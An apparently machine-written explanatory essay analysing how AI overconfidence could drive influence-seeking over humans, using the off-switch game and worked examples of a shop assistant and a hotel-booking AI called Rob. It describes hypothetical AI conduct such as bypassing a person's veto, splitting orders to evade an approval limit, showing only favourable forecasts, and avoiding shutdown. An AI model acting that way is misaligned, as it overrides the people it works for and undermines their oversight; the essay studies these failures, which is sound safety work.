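# AI overconfidence as a cause of influence-seeking over humans

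## What does it mean for an AI to be overconfident relative to a person?

An AI system that acts for a person must often decide whose judgment to follow. For example, an assistant that orders stock for a shop can place an order itself or check with the owner first. Even if both want only for the shop to do well, they may disagree about whether ordering forty crates of oranges will help. Deference means letting the other party's judgment settle the disagreement, and influence-seeking means acting to gain more say than one's role provides.

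Overconfidence is one proposed cause of influence-seeking. An AI that overrates its own estimates, or underrates the person's, may calculate that things go better when it has more say, even if it has no hostile goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an AI that can submit to a person's veto or bypass it, and warns that an agent "overconfident in its utility evaluations will be difficult to correct". Utility here means how good an outcome is for the person. But "overconfident" covers several different errors, and not all of them have this effect.

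### Calibration and its scores

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of success. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example that, of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. If an AI gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it had given the same answers at 60% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything more. Calibration is therefore separate from accuracy (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). It is also a property of a set of answers rather than of any single answer.

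Researchers mostly use two scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the example, all 100 answers fall into one bin, so the error is |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20. The error can change with the choice of bins. It also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, since an AI that claimed 40% confidence and was right 60% of the time would get the same 0.20. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.20 here. This difference can still average out to zero if an AI is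 overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Each of the 60 right answers scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the 40 wrong ones scores 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.28. The overconfident AI therefore did worse than an AI that answered "50%" every time, which would have scored 0.25.

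*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, splits the Brier score into a calibration loss and a term for telling different outcomes apart. In the example, 0.04 of the 0.28 is calibration loss, which would disappear if the AI said 60%. The other 0.24 would remain because the AI gives the same confidence to its right and wrong answers. ECE doesn't measure this second failing. It is zero both for an AI that says 60% every time and for one that says 100% when right and 0% when wrong. The difference matters a lot for deference, because only the second AI can tell which decisions to hand over.

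Assessing a language model's overconfidence also requires choosing which measure of confidence to score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer, and they note that one can be well calibrated while another is not. The estimate that guides the AI's choices is the one that matters for influence, and it may differ from the stated one, as when an AI says it is 80% confident but acts as if it were 99% confident.

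### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) identifies three meanings of "overconfidence" in the psychology literature.

Overestimation is believing one has done better than one has, as when a student thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mistake in coding agents that predict a 77% success rate but succeed on 22% of their tasks. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when the student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

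Overestimating your own performance and ranking yourself above others are different traits. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores yet place themselves below others, and that on easy tasks both errors reverse. They attribute this to poor information rather than vanity. People know little about their own performance and less about everyone else's, so they pull both estimates towards what they expected beforehand, especially the estimate for others. For example, a student who expects a score of 5 on a quiz so hard that everyone, herself included, gets 2 might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the rest. So evidence that an AI is too sure of its answers to hard questions does not establish that it ranks itself above the person it works for. If it follows the human pattern, it might rank itself below them.

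We cannot tell overestimation from overprecision in the 80% example either, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measurements. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask something more, for example how many answers the AI expects to get right in total and how sure it is of that number.

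Overprecision is easiest to see where an AI estimates the value of an action. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, an economic model of delegated decisions, describes it as exaggerated faith in one's own information. Suppose the assistant expects the oranges to earn the shop $1,000, with normally distributed errors and an accurate standard deviation of $2,000. The order then has about a 31% chance of losing money. An overprecise assistant with the same best guess but a standard deviation of $400 puts that chance below 1%, so it sees almost no reason to ask. Espitia shows that a firm can sometimes gain from an overprecise employee, but only where the conflict between the firm's goals and the employee's varies with circumstances, and that overprecision does harm where they share goals.

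### Why the comparison decides

An AI's overconfidence alone doesn't settle who should decide. An AI that is right 60% of the time but thinks it is right 80% of the time is still a better judge than an owner who would be right only half the time. The cases below keep the AI's true accuracy at 60% and vary the other figures.

| AI's estimate of itself | AI's estimate of the person | Person's true accuracy | AI's comparison favours | More often right |
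|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | AI | AI |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | AI | Person |
| 60% | 50% | 70% | AI | Person |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | Person | Person |

An AI that is perfectly calibrated about itself can still wrongly keep the decision if it underrates the person (third row). An AI that overestimates itself and the person equally still defers when it should (fourth row). Overplacement is the AI's believed lead over the person minus its true lead, and it causes harm once it is large enough to reverse the ranking. It is 20 points in each of the first three rows, but it does no harm in the first because the AI still ranks itself and the person correctly.

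*When Thinking Pays Off* sets out the same comparison from the person's side. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts an AI's recommendation when

$$P_{\mathrm{AI}}\ \ge\ P_{\mathrm{H}}-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

where the two P's are the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ is the gain from a right decision, β the loss from a wrong one and λ the effort of working the problem out. With a gain and loss of 1 and an effort of 0.2, a person who is right 70% of the time will rationally follow an AI that is right only 60% of the time. Presumably the reverse holds as well: asking takes time, so even a calibrated AI has some reason not to consult the owner about every orange. Nor must one side always decide alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes cases where the AI should replace the person from cases where a person with AI assistance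 does better than either would alone.

Persistent disagreement between two parties gives some reason to expect overplacement. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Hanson and Cowen (2007) review theoretical results on which honest truth-seekers with the same prior beliefs should not knowingly disagree. They attribute typical human disagreement partly to each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. Evidence on language models is indirect. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had three models answer in the role of an expert or a layman. The models' stated confidence changed with the role, while their accuracy stayed much the same. This reveals stereotypes about who is reliable, but it does not provide the comparison needed for the table, which is between a model's estimate of itself and its estimate of an actual person whose record is known.

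### Four forms of influence

An AI whose comparison comes out in its own favour can gain influence in four ways:

- Keeping a decision: the assistant places the order when it could have asked.
- Removing a veto: the owner must approve anything above $1,000, so the assistant splits the order into three smaller ones.
- Persuading the decider: the owner still approves the order, after the assistant has shown only the forecasts that favour it.
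- Obtaining authority: the owner raises the limit to $10,000, at the assistant's request or because its confidence made an impression.

An agent can want any of these without wanting power for its own sake. In *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control*, Van den Steen (2010) models people who disagree about the right course of action and value control only because they believe their own decisions are better. The more they disagree, the more they value control. In a separate paper, Van den Steen treats persuasion and authority as alternatives, whose advantages and disadvantages a manager weighs when a subordinate openly disagrees. If AI systems make similar trade-offs, closing one route to influence will make the others more attractive.

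Persuasion is the easiest of the four to overlook, since the person remains free to say no. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice and measures its influence as the share of behaviour that follows the advice. That share grows with messages that build reliance and fades with disuse. For example, if the share is 20%, a twentieth of it fades each round, and a message converts a tenth of the behaviour that is still independent, the next share is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 27%. Oberman's advisor works for approval and is not overconfident, so the model shows how an AI could gain influence through advice, but not that overconfidence would lead it to seek that influence. The model also leaves out the person who uses the advice to form a different plan.

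### Thinking it knows better, or wanting power

Most writing on AI and power concerns a different motive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) focuses on an AI system's efforts to gain and keep power its designers never meant it to have, "arising from problems with that system's objectives". An overconfident AI seeks influence because of what it believes about its own judgment, so it should respond differently to evidence. If the shop assistant sought influence because it trusted its own judgment, it should seek less after seeing that the owner's orders have sold better than its own. An assistant pursuing its own goals would have no such reason to seek less, since it would see a more capable owner only as a more capable obstacle to those goals.

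In practice, overconfidence can be hard to tell apart from a wish for control. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, tested people under a payment scheme designed to make honest reports pay best. The subjects still overstated their true beliefs about themselves by 18% to gain control, and such non-monetary motives accounted for at least 68% of what would normally be counted as overconfidence. An AI's high stated confidence may likewise reflect a wish for control rather than a mistaken belief.

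In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises an objection to the argument from goals that also bears on the argument from beliefs. An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI might calculate that the shop would do better under its control but still leave the owner in charge, because it also values the owner being in charge.

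### The chain of premises

The case for overconfidence as a cause of influence-seeking therefore needs several separate claims:

1. Stake: the AI cares about the outcome, in the sense that its choices depend on how well things turn out for the person.
2. Comparison: it estimates how good its own judgment is and how good the person's is.
3. Action: when the comparison favours its own judgment, it acts to gain more say.
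4. Reach: at least one of the four forms of influence is open to it.

If all four hold and the AI overplaces itself enough to get the ranking wrong, it will seek influence that makes the outcome worse by its own standard.

Each of the four premises can fail. The first fails if a language model's choices follow the wording of its instructions rather than an estimate of the outcome. The second fails if the model has a view of its own accuracy but none of the user's. Thorstad's scruples, or a rule to ask first, would make the third fail. The fourth is harder to break than it looks, because an AI that can only talk can still persuade people. None of the four requires overconfidence, which determines only whether the influence is warranted. An AI that is right more often than the person, and is calibrated about both its own accuracy and the person's, satisfies them just as well.

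## When does an AI that shares a person's goals let the person decide?

Suppose an AI wants only what is good for a person, and compares its own judgment with hers. At least in the simple setting of the off-switch game, we can work out exactly whether it will keep the decision for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to address the worry that an AI with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it achieves nothing once it is off. As Stuart Russell, a coauthor, had put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Soares and colleagues had tried to adjust the objective so that an AI would accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the AI can have a positive reason to leave the switch alone, because it is uncertain about what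 the person wants.

### Three moves

The game has one person and one AI, and the AI moves first. It is considering one action, such as ordering the forty crates of oranges for the shop. The action is worth U to the person, and doing nothing is worth zero. The person knows U when she sees the proposal, although she couldn't have written down a formula for her preferences in advance. The AI has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for her answer, or do nothing.

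| AI's move | Outcome if she would approve | Outcome if she would veto |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Every entry is the person's utility, U, and the AI tries to maximise only that. The two can therefore disagree only about what U is. The AI may be unsure of her tastes or of the facts. For example, an assistant may know exactly how much the owner cares about profit but not know, as she does, that the council will close the street next week.

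"Act" stands for any way of bypassing the person, from placing the order without telling her to disabling an off switch. It covers two of the four forms of influence, keeping a decision and removing a veto. The game has no move for persuading the person or obtaining more authority from her.

Write π(U) for the chance that she approves an action worth U. The AI's incentive to defer is the value of asking minus the value of the best thing it could do alone:

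$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Here E means the average over the AI's own beliefs. The AI asks if Δ is positive and decides alone if Δ is negative. Deciding alone means acting when it expects U to be positive and doing nothing when it expects U to be negative. So an AI can also keep a decision from the person by staying silent. For example, an assistant convinced that oranges would lose money never brings them up, so the owner has nothing to approve.

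Asking the owner can be better than the AI's best move alone only if her answer depends on U. If she approved orders by tossing a coin, asking about an order with an expected value of $1,000 would be worth $500, so the assistant would do better to place the order without asking. With any approval rate unrelated to U, asking could at best tie with the AI's best move alone. Uncertainty about U makes no difference by itself, because an AI that has no way to learn more about U should act as if its average estimate were the truth.

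### Asking a person who makes no errors

Suppose the owner approves every order that would do good and vetoes every order that would do harm. If U is positive, she approves, and asking leads to the same result as acting. If U is negative, she vetoes, and the shop gets zero instead of a loss. Asking is therefore at least as good as acting for every value of U. It is also at least as good as doing nothing, since she never approves a harmful order.

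An option that is no worse in any single case can't be worse on average, whatever probabilities the AI gives to the cases. This is why confidence doesn't matter here. An AI that is 99.9% sure about the oranges still loses nothing by asking, and as long as it gives some chance both to a gain and to a loss, it expects to do strictly better by asking. The formula becomes

$$\Delta=\min\{\,P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,\}$$

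The first quantity is the expected good that the AI would forgo by doing nothing. The second is the expected harm that the person's veto prevents, which is what the AI gains by asking instead of acting. The overall gain from asking is the smaller of the two, because the AI compares asking with the better of its two options without her, acting or doing nothing.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because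 it avoids a 40% chance of a bad booking, with an average loss of 20.

Neth also considers a more confident Rob. If the range runs from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40, while asking gives a 90% chance of an average payoff of 45, which is worth 40.5. Rob still asks, but his incentive to do so falls from 8 to 0.5, and Neth calculates that about a 1.2% chance of a misleading answer would remove it.

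Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, according to which free information never makes a rational decision-maker expect to do worse. The comparison is close, but Neth points out that when Rob defers, it learns Alice's answer and also gives up the option of ignoring it. If Alice never errs, losing that option makes no difference, because Rob would follow her answer anyway. If she errs 2% of the time, the confident Rob would do slightly better by booking than by deferring, but it would have no objection to hearing her answer if it could still book afterwards. An AI can therefore ask for a person's view without letting her decide.

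### An AI that is certain

Suppose instead that the AI is certain of U. Say the assistant is sure that the order will earn $1,000, and the owner approves orders like this one 95% of the time. Asking is worth 0.95 × $1,000 = $950, which is $50 less than acting. Or say it is sure that the order will lose $1,000 and that she would wrongly approve it 5% of the time. Asking then has an expected cost of $50, and doing nothing costs nothing. In symbols, when the AI is certain that U has the value u,

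$$\Delta=\begin{cases}-u\,(1-\pi(u)) & \text{if } u>0\\[2pt] u\,\pi(u) & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

Neither line can be positive. The first is zero only if she always approves the good action, and the second only if she always vetoes the bad one. A certain AI therefore never gains by asking, and it is willing to ask only if the person makes no errors, when asking and deciding alone come out equal. (The formula printed in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has the two cases the wrong way round, which would make Δ never negative. The conclusion they draw is the correct one.)

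This is reasonable if the AI really does know U. A person who might get the decision wrong can then only make things worse, and the AI would help her by preventing the mistake. But the calculation uses only what the AI believes, so an AI that is wrongly certain of U makes the same choice as one that knows it.

### Asking a person who sometimes errs

Real people are less reliable than the error-free owner but more reliable than the coin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's choices have little to do with whether the car is driving well.

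To put numbers on such cases, they model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

She never errs at β = 0, and she errs more often as β increases, approaching half the time as β grows without limit. When β is $500, for example, she approves an order worth $500 about 73% of the time and one worth $1,500 about 95% of the time.

They also assume that the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is its best guess, and the standard deviation is how unsure it is. For a normal distribution, a standard identity splits the value of asking in two:

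$$\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$$

where π′ is the slope of π, meaning how much likelier she is to approve an action when it is worth slightly more. If μ is positive, the AI's best move alone is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′(U)] minus μ times the chance of a veto. If μ is negative, its best move alone is to do nothing, and the same steps lead to the chance of an approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a correction whenever the person overrides the AI's best guess, so one formula covers both cases:

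$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(\text{correction})$$

The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they happened at random. Each one would lose the |μ| that the AI expected to gain or save. The first term is the gain from corrections not being random. It is large when the person's approval closely follows the action's real value and the AI has a lot to learn from her.

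The shop assistant expects $1,000 from the oranges, with a standard deviation of $2,000. Suppose the human error rate ε, the probability that the owner approves a bad order or vetoes a good one, is 10% whatever the stakes. The probability that she approves then jumps from 10% to 90% at the break-even point, so the average slope is 0.8 times the height of the assistant's bell curve there, and the first term is $563. She would veto the order about 35% of the time, which would cost $347 if the vetoes were random. Asking therefore gains $216, compared with $396 if the owner made no errors.

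The AI therefore never has a positive incentive to ask a person whose approval doesn't, on average, rise with the value of the action. If the AI's best guess of that value is exactly zero, the second term vanishes, and the AI asks a person however error-prone she is, as long as her approval rises at least slightly, on average, with the value. The AI learns little by asking a person who approves almost everything, since she would approve this order too, so it loses nothing by asking her but has no reason to protect her veto.

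### Which of her errors matter

The normal belief and the particular curve for π simplify the algebra, but there is no reason to think either describes a real AI or person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes both assumptions and shows that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the AI's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance p that the action is good, the average gain g if it is good, the average harm h if it is bad, the chance r₊ that the person approves a good action, and the chance r₋ that she vetoes a bad one.

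The displayed version of their theorem contains a slip in notation, but the version in the proof is sound. In the symbols used here, acting is worth pg − (1 − p)h, doing nothing is worth zero, and asking is worth

$$p\,r_+\,g-(1-p)(1-r_-)\,h$$

Subtracting the value of acting gives a simple rule. The AI prefers asking to acting when

$$(1-p)\,r_-\,h\;>\;p\,(1-r_+)\,g$$

The left side is the harm that her correct vetoes prevent, and the right side is the good that her mistaken vetoes destroy. Wrongly approved actions appear on neither side, because the AI would have taken those actions anyway. (They do count against asking when the alternative is to do nothing.)

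The hotel example shows how much this matters. Rob has the same belief as in the original example, but there are now two versions of Alice. A careless Alice lets half of the bad bookings through, and a cautious Alice turns down half of the good ones.

| | Careless Alice | Cautious Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the booking is good (p) | 60% | 60% |
| Average gain if good (g) | 30 | 30 |
| Average harm if bad (h) | 20 | 20 |
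| Approves a good booking (r₊) | 90% | 50% |
| Vetoes a bad booking (r₋) | 50% | 90% |
| Value of booking outright | 10 | 10 |
| Value of asking | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| Rob's choice | Ask | Book |

Rob consults Alice if she is careless but bypasses her if she is cautious. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on such an incentive for oversight, because people usually want a cautious overseer for a powerful system.

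Two kinds of overconfidence lower Δ, and they affect different numbers among the five. An overprecise AI with a favourable best guess underestimates (1 − p)h, the harm that remains for the person to prevent. An AI that underrates the person sets r₊ and r₋ too low.

### Learning what the person wants

In the models so far, the AI starts with a belief about U. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also model how the AI forms that belief. The person first sends a message listing comparisons between options ("I prefer this one to that one"). The AI uses these to estimate her utility with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that produces a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for every option. It then chooses among the usual three moves. Her comparisons and her later veto both contain random noise, so she sometimes confuses options of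 similar value.

The earlier conclusions still hold. If the person's decisions are free of noise, the AI never has a reason to avoid her supervision. If they are noisy, the AI defers to her only if it is uncertain enough about her utility.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. The theorem already implies this result, so it mostly serves as a check on the mathematics. A more useful result is that three methods of tracking uncertainty, ranging from a quick approximation to computationally intensive sampling, led to fairly similar decisions. This suggests that a rough idea of its own uncertainty may be most of what an AI needs.

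Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens if asking lowers the payoff. An AI with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a person who makes no errors, because it expects asking to lead at best to the same result as deciding alone, minus the loss from asking. An uncertain AI still asks if it expects to gain more than that loss. In the hotel example, a loss of 1 would not stop the Rob whose incentive is 8, but it would stop the confident Rob whose incentive is 0.5. They advise a person who values her veto not to penalise the AI for asking.

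The same three authors object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a person who errs as someone trying to minimise her own utility. This is psychologically odd, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, because with only two answers available every error means giving the worse one. They also complain, fairly, that the AI in that model never learns anything about the person's preferences.

A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), identifies a way an AI could come to underrate a person who isn't making errors. Suppose the owner can't rank two suppliers because one is cheaper and the other treats its workers better. If she is forced to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which looks like unreliability to the AI. Benavoli and colleagues note that developers usually collect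 preference data for language models this way, by asking people to pick one of two answers with no option to call them incomparable. Such data could produce overplacement even in an AI that draws sensible conclusions from it.

In all of these versions, the AI makes one decision about one action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps. At each step, the AI either acts on its own or asks, and the off-switch game is the case with only one step. In the extended model, the AI's reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned from, not from built-in uncertainty about the person's utility.

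Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that seems more serious, which is that the AI in their game can get further information only from the person's answer. If the assistant could learn as much from a week of sales figures, it might prefer to bypass the owner's veto, read the figures and then decide. The guarantee for an error-free person also no longer holds once each side has information that the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* contains cases in which an AI assisting a perfectly rational person still avoids shutdown.

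### How uncertain should a designer make it?

If uncertainty makes an AI defer, a designer might want to add as much of it as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea with a variation on their game. A designer builds an AI for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how the value of the action varies across customers, and once the AI is in use, it will receive a noisy signal of the action's value to this customer. The designer can make the AI more uncertain by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is.

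As the AI's uncertainty grows, its incentive to defer rises steadily, but its value to the customer rises to a peak and then falls. The peak comes where the AI's uncertainty equals the true posterior uncertainty, which is what remains after the signal has been given the correct weight. Decision theory leads us to expect this, because an agent whose beliefs match the evidence makes the best choices the evidence allows. An assistant that discounts the owner's sales records too heavily will propose whatever suits the average shop, and she will keep turning down orders that it should have known she didn't want.

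In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, raising an AI's incentive to defer to a given level sacrificed more value when the AI had more actions to choose from. This is probably because a person can veto a bad proposal but can't replace it with a better one, so they depend more on the AI's first choice when there are more ways to choose badly. The researchers infer that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex.

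Besides warning about overconfident agents, they therefore warn that an underconfident one will be "ineffective", and they conclude that designers should represent the AI's uncertainty accurately. But accuracy is the best policy here only because the simulations measure nothing except the value of the outcome to the customer. That value peaks when the AI's uncertainty is accurate, while deference keeps rising as the AI becomes less sure of itself. A designer who also values human control for its own sake, or who doubts her estimate of the true uncertainty, has a reason to accept some loss of value and make the AI less sure of itself than the evidence warrants.

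## How much overconfidence does it take to stop the AI from deferring?

Overconfidence and human error both weaken an AI's reason to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why AI systems might resist human override, also notes this. A short formula shows how fast that reason weakens.

### The tolerance for human error

Suppose the action looks good on average, so that without the person the AI would simply act. Suppose also that she errs at the same rate ε whether the action is good or bad. Write G for the expected gain, the mean of max(U, 0), and L for the expected loss, the mean of max(−U, 0). Acting is worth G − L. If the AI asks, she lets through a share 1 − ε of the gains and a share ε of the losses, so asking is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Subtracting one from the other gives the incentive to defer:

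$$\Delta=L-\varepsilon\,(G+L)$$

A person who never erred would save the AI the whole expected loss, L. Each error she makes, in either direction, costs the size of whatever was at stake, and G + L is the average size of the stake, E|U|. The AI therefore defers only if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{G+L}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]}{\mathbb{E}|U|}$$

The right-hand side is the AI's tolerance for human error. It comes from setting the two error rates equal in the rule that Wängberg and colleagues derived for separate rates. If the action looks bad on average, G replaces L in the numerator. Either way, the tolerance can't exceed 50%, because the numerator is the smaller of G and L, which is at most half their sum.

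In the original hotel example, where Rob believes in a range from −40 to 60, L is 0.4 × 20 = 8 and G is 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the tolerance is 8/26, or 30.8%. Rob should let Alice decide even if she gets three bookings in ten wrong. (This figure is a worked illustration, as are those for the overprecise and overplacing versions of Rob. Neth's own threshold is for a Rob who is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel.)

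### An estimate that is too exact

If Rob is overprecise, its best guess of 10 is still correct, but it believes the booking is worth between −5 and 25 when the true range is −40 to 60. It therefore sees only a one-in-six chance of a bad booking, which would lose 2.5 on average, and its tolerance drops to 3.8%.

Suppose Alice errs 10% of the time and Rob knows this. Rob calculates that her mistakes would lose more value than her vetoes would save, so it expects to gain 0.67 by booking without her. In fact, her vetoes would have saved 8 and her mistakes would have lost 2.6, so bypassing her loses 5.4, more than half of what the booking was worth on average.

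This is a lot of overprecision. If Rob gave a range that it was 90% sure contained the booking's value, the range would contain the true value only 27% of the time. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues report that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Rob's 90% ranges would also contain the truth 50% of the time if it believed the value lay between about −18 and 38. Its tolerance would then be 18%, so it would still defer to an Alice who errs 10% of the time, but not to one who errs 20%.

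The amount of overprecision needed to stop Rob from deferring therefore depends on how good Alice is. In the table, Rob's best guess is always 10 and the true range is always 100 wide.

| Alice's error rate | Rob stops asking if it believes in a range narrower than | How often Rob's 90% range would then contain the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 29% |
| 10% | 40 | 36% |
| 20% | 60 | 54% |
| 25% | 75 | 67% |
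| 30.8% | 100 | 90% |

Rob can be badly overprecise and still ask a competent Alice, but a little overprecision is enough to stop it from asking when her competence makes her barely worth asking.

Once Rob's range is narrower than 20, it no longer includes any bad bookings and the tolerance is zero. Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to keep an AI willing to defer by using models that measure uncertainty, but this is not enough if the whole range is positive. A Rob who believes in a range from 5 to 15 is certain that the booking is good, although it is unsure how good. It would have a reason to ask Alice only if it doubted that the booking was good, so it never defers to her if she is fallible.

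So far Alice's error rate has been the same for every booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err mostly when little is at stake. Overprecision then has a second effect, because a Rob that underestimates how much is at stake also underestimates how carefully Alice will choose. Suppose Alice tosses a coin to decide on any booking worth between −10 and 10 and never errs otherwise. She gets 10% of bookings wrong, but the average loss from these mistakes is only 0.5 per booking, so Rob would lose 7.5 per booking by bypassing her. An overprecise Rob that thinks bookings are worth between −5 and 25 expects her to toss a coin for half of them and so to get 25% of all bookings wrong. It expects these mistakes to lose an average of 1.04 per booking, which is more than the 0.42 it expects her vetoes to save.

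### A person who seems worse than she is

Overplacement can also lead Rob to bypass Alice. If Rob has the correct range, from −40 to 60, but believes that Alice errs 35% of the time when she really errs 10% of the time, its tolerance is still the correct 30.8%. It bypasses her because 35% is above that tolerance. It expects to gain 1.1 by doing so but actually loses 5.4.

| Rob | Believed range | Believed error rate | Tolerance | Choice | Expected gain from bypassing Alice | True gain from bypassing Alice |
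|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −40 to 60 | 10% | 30.8% | Ask | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Overprecise | −5 to 25 | 10% | 3.8% | Book | 0.67 | −5.4 |
| Overplacing | −40 to 60 | 35% | 30.8% | Book | 1.1 | −5.4 |
| Mildly both | −18 to 38 | 20% | 18% | Book | 0.26 | −5.4 |

The true figure is the same in every row because it depends only on the hotel and on Alice's real error rate. Rob's beliefs affect the outcome only by changing what it does. In the last row, neither mistake alone would stop Rob from asking Alice. It would still ask if it had that range but knew that she errs 10% of the time, or if it thought that she errs 20% of the time but had the correct range. Someone who tested the two kinds of overconfidence separately and found each tolerable could therefore still end up with an AI that bypasses people.

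The two mistakes also differ in how easily experience corrects them. Even if it never asks Alice, the overprecise Rob will find that 70% of its bookings turn out better or worse than it thought possible. The overplacing Rob gets no such surprise, because its forecasts about hotels are accurate. As long as it books without asking, it never hears Alice's answers, so it doesn't learn that she is right nine times out of ten.

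An AI can overestimate a person's error rate in several ways, such as by assuming it is the same for different kinds of decisions. Wängberg and colleagues say that people choose badly because their preferences are inconsistent or because they can't process data fast enough, as in stock trades that take milliseconds. Being too slow at trading has little to do with whether Alice knows which hotels she likes, so an AI that had watched her trade and applied the same error rate to her travel would underrate her. *local trust*, a post about deference on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that expertise is nearly always limited in scope. We follow a weather service on rain, for example, but not on share prices.

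A person's modesty could also mislead an AI. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) studies experts who are not certain that they deserve deference. Standard theories of deference fail for such experts, and the paper proposes a weaker principle under which deferring to them can still be rational. If Alice says she might be wrong about the hotel, she may simply be well calibrated, and Rob would be mistaken to raise its estimate of her error rate only because she said so.

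### Misleading answers

For Neth's confident Rob, with a range from −10 to 90, the expected loss is 0.5 and the average stake is 41. The formula gives a tolerance of 0.5/41, which matches Neth's figure of about 1.2%.

Yet this Rob's range is 100 wide, the same width as that of the original Rob, who tolerates 30.8%. Only the best guess has changed, from 10 to 40. An AI can therefore lose nearly all of its reason to defer by being optimistic about its plan, without being overprecise. Rob is not overconfident if the optimism is justified. But if the true range is still −40 to 60, Rob has made a mistake that checking the width of its estimates would not reveal.

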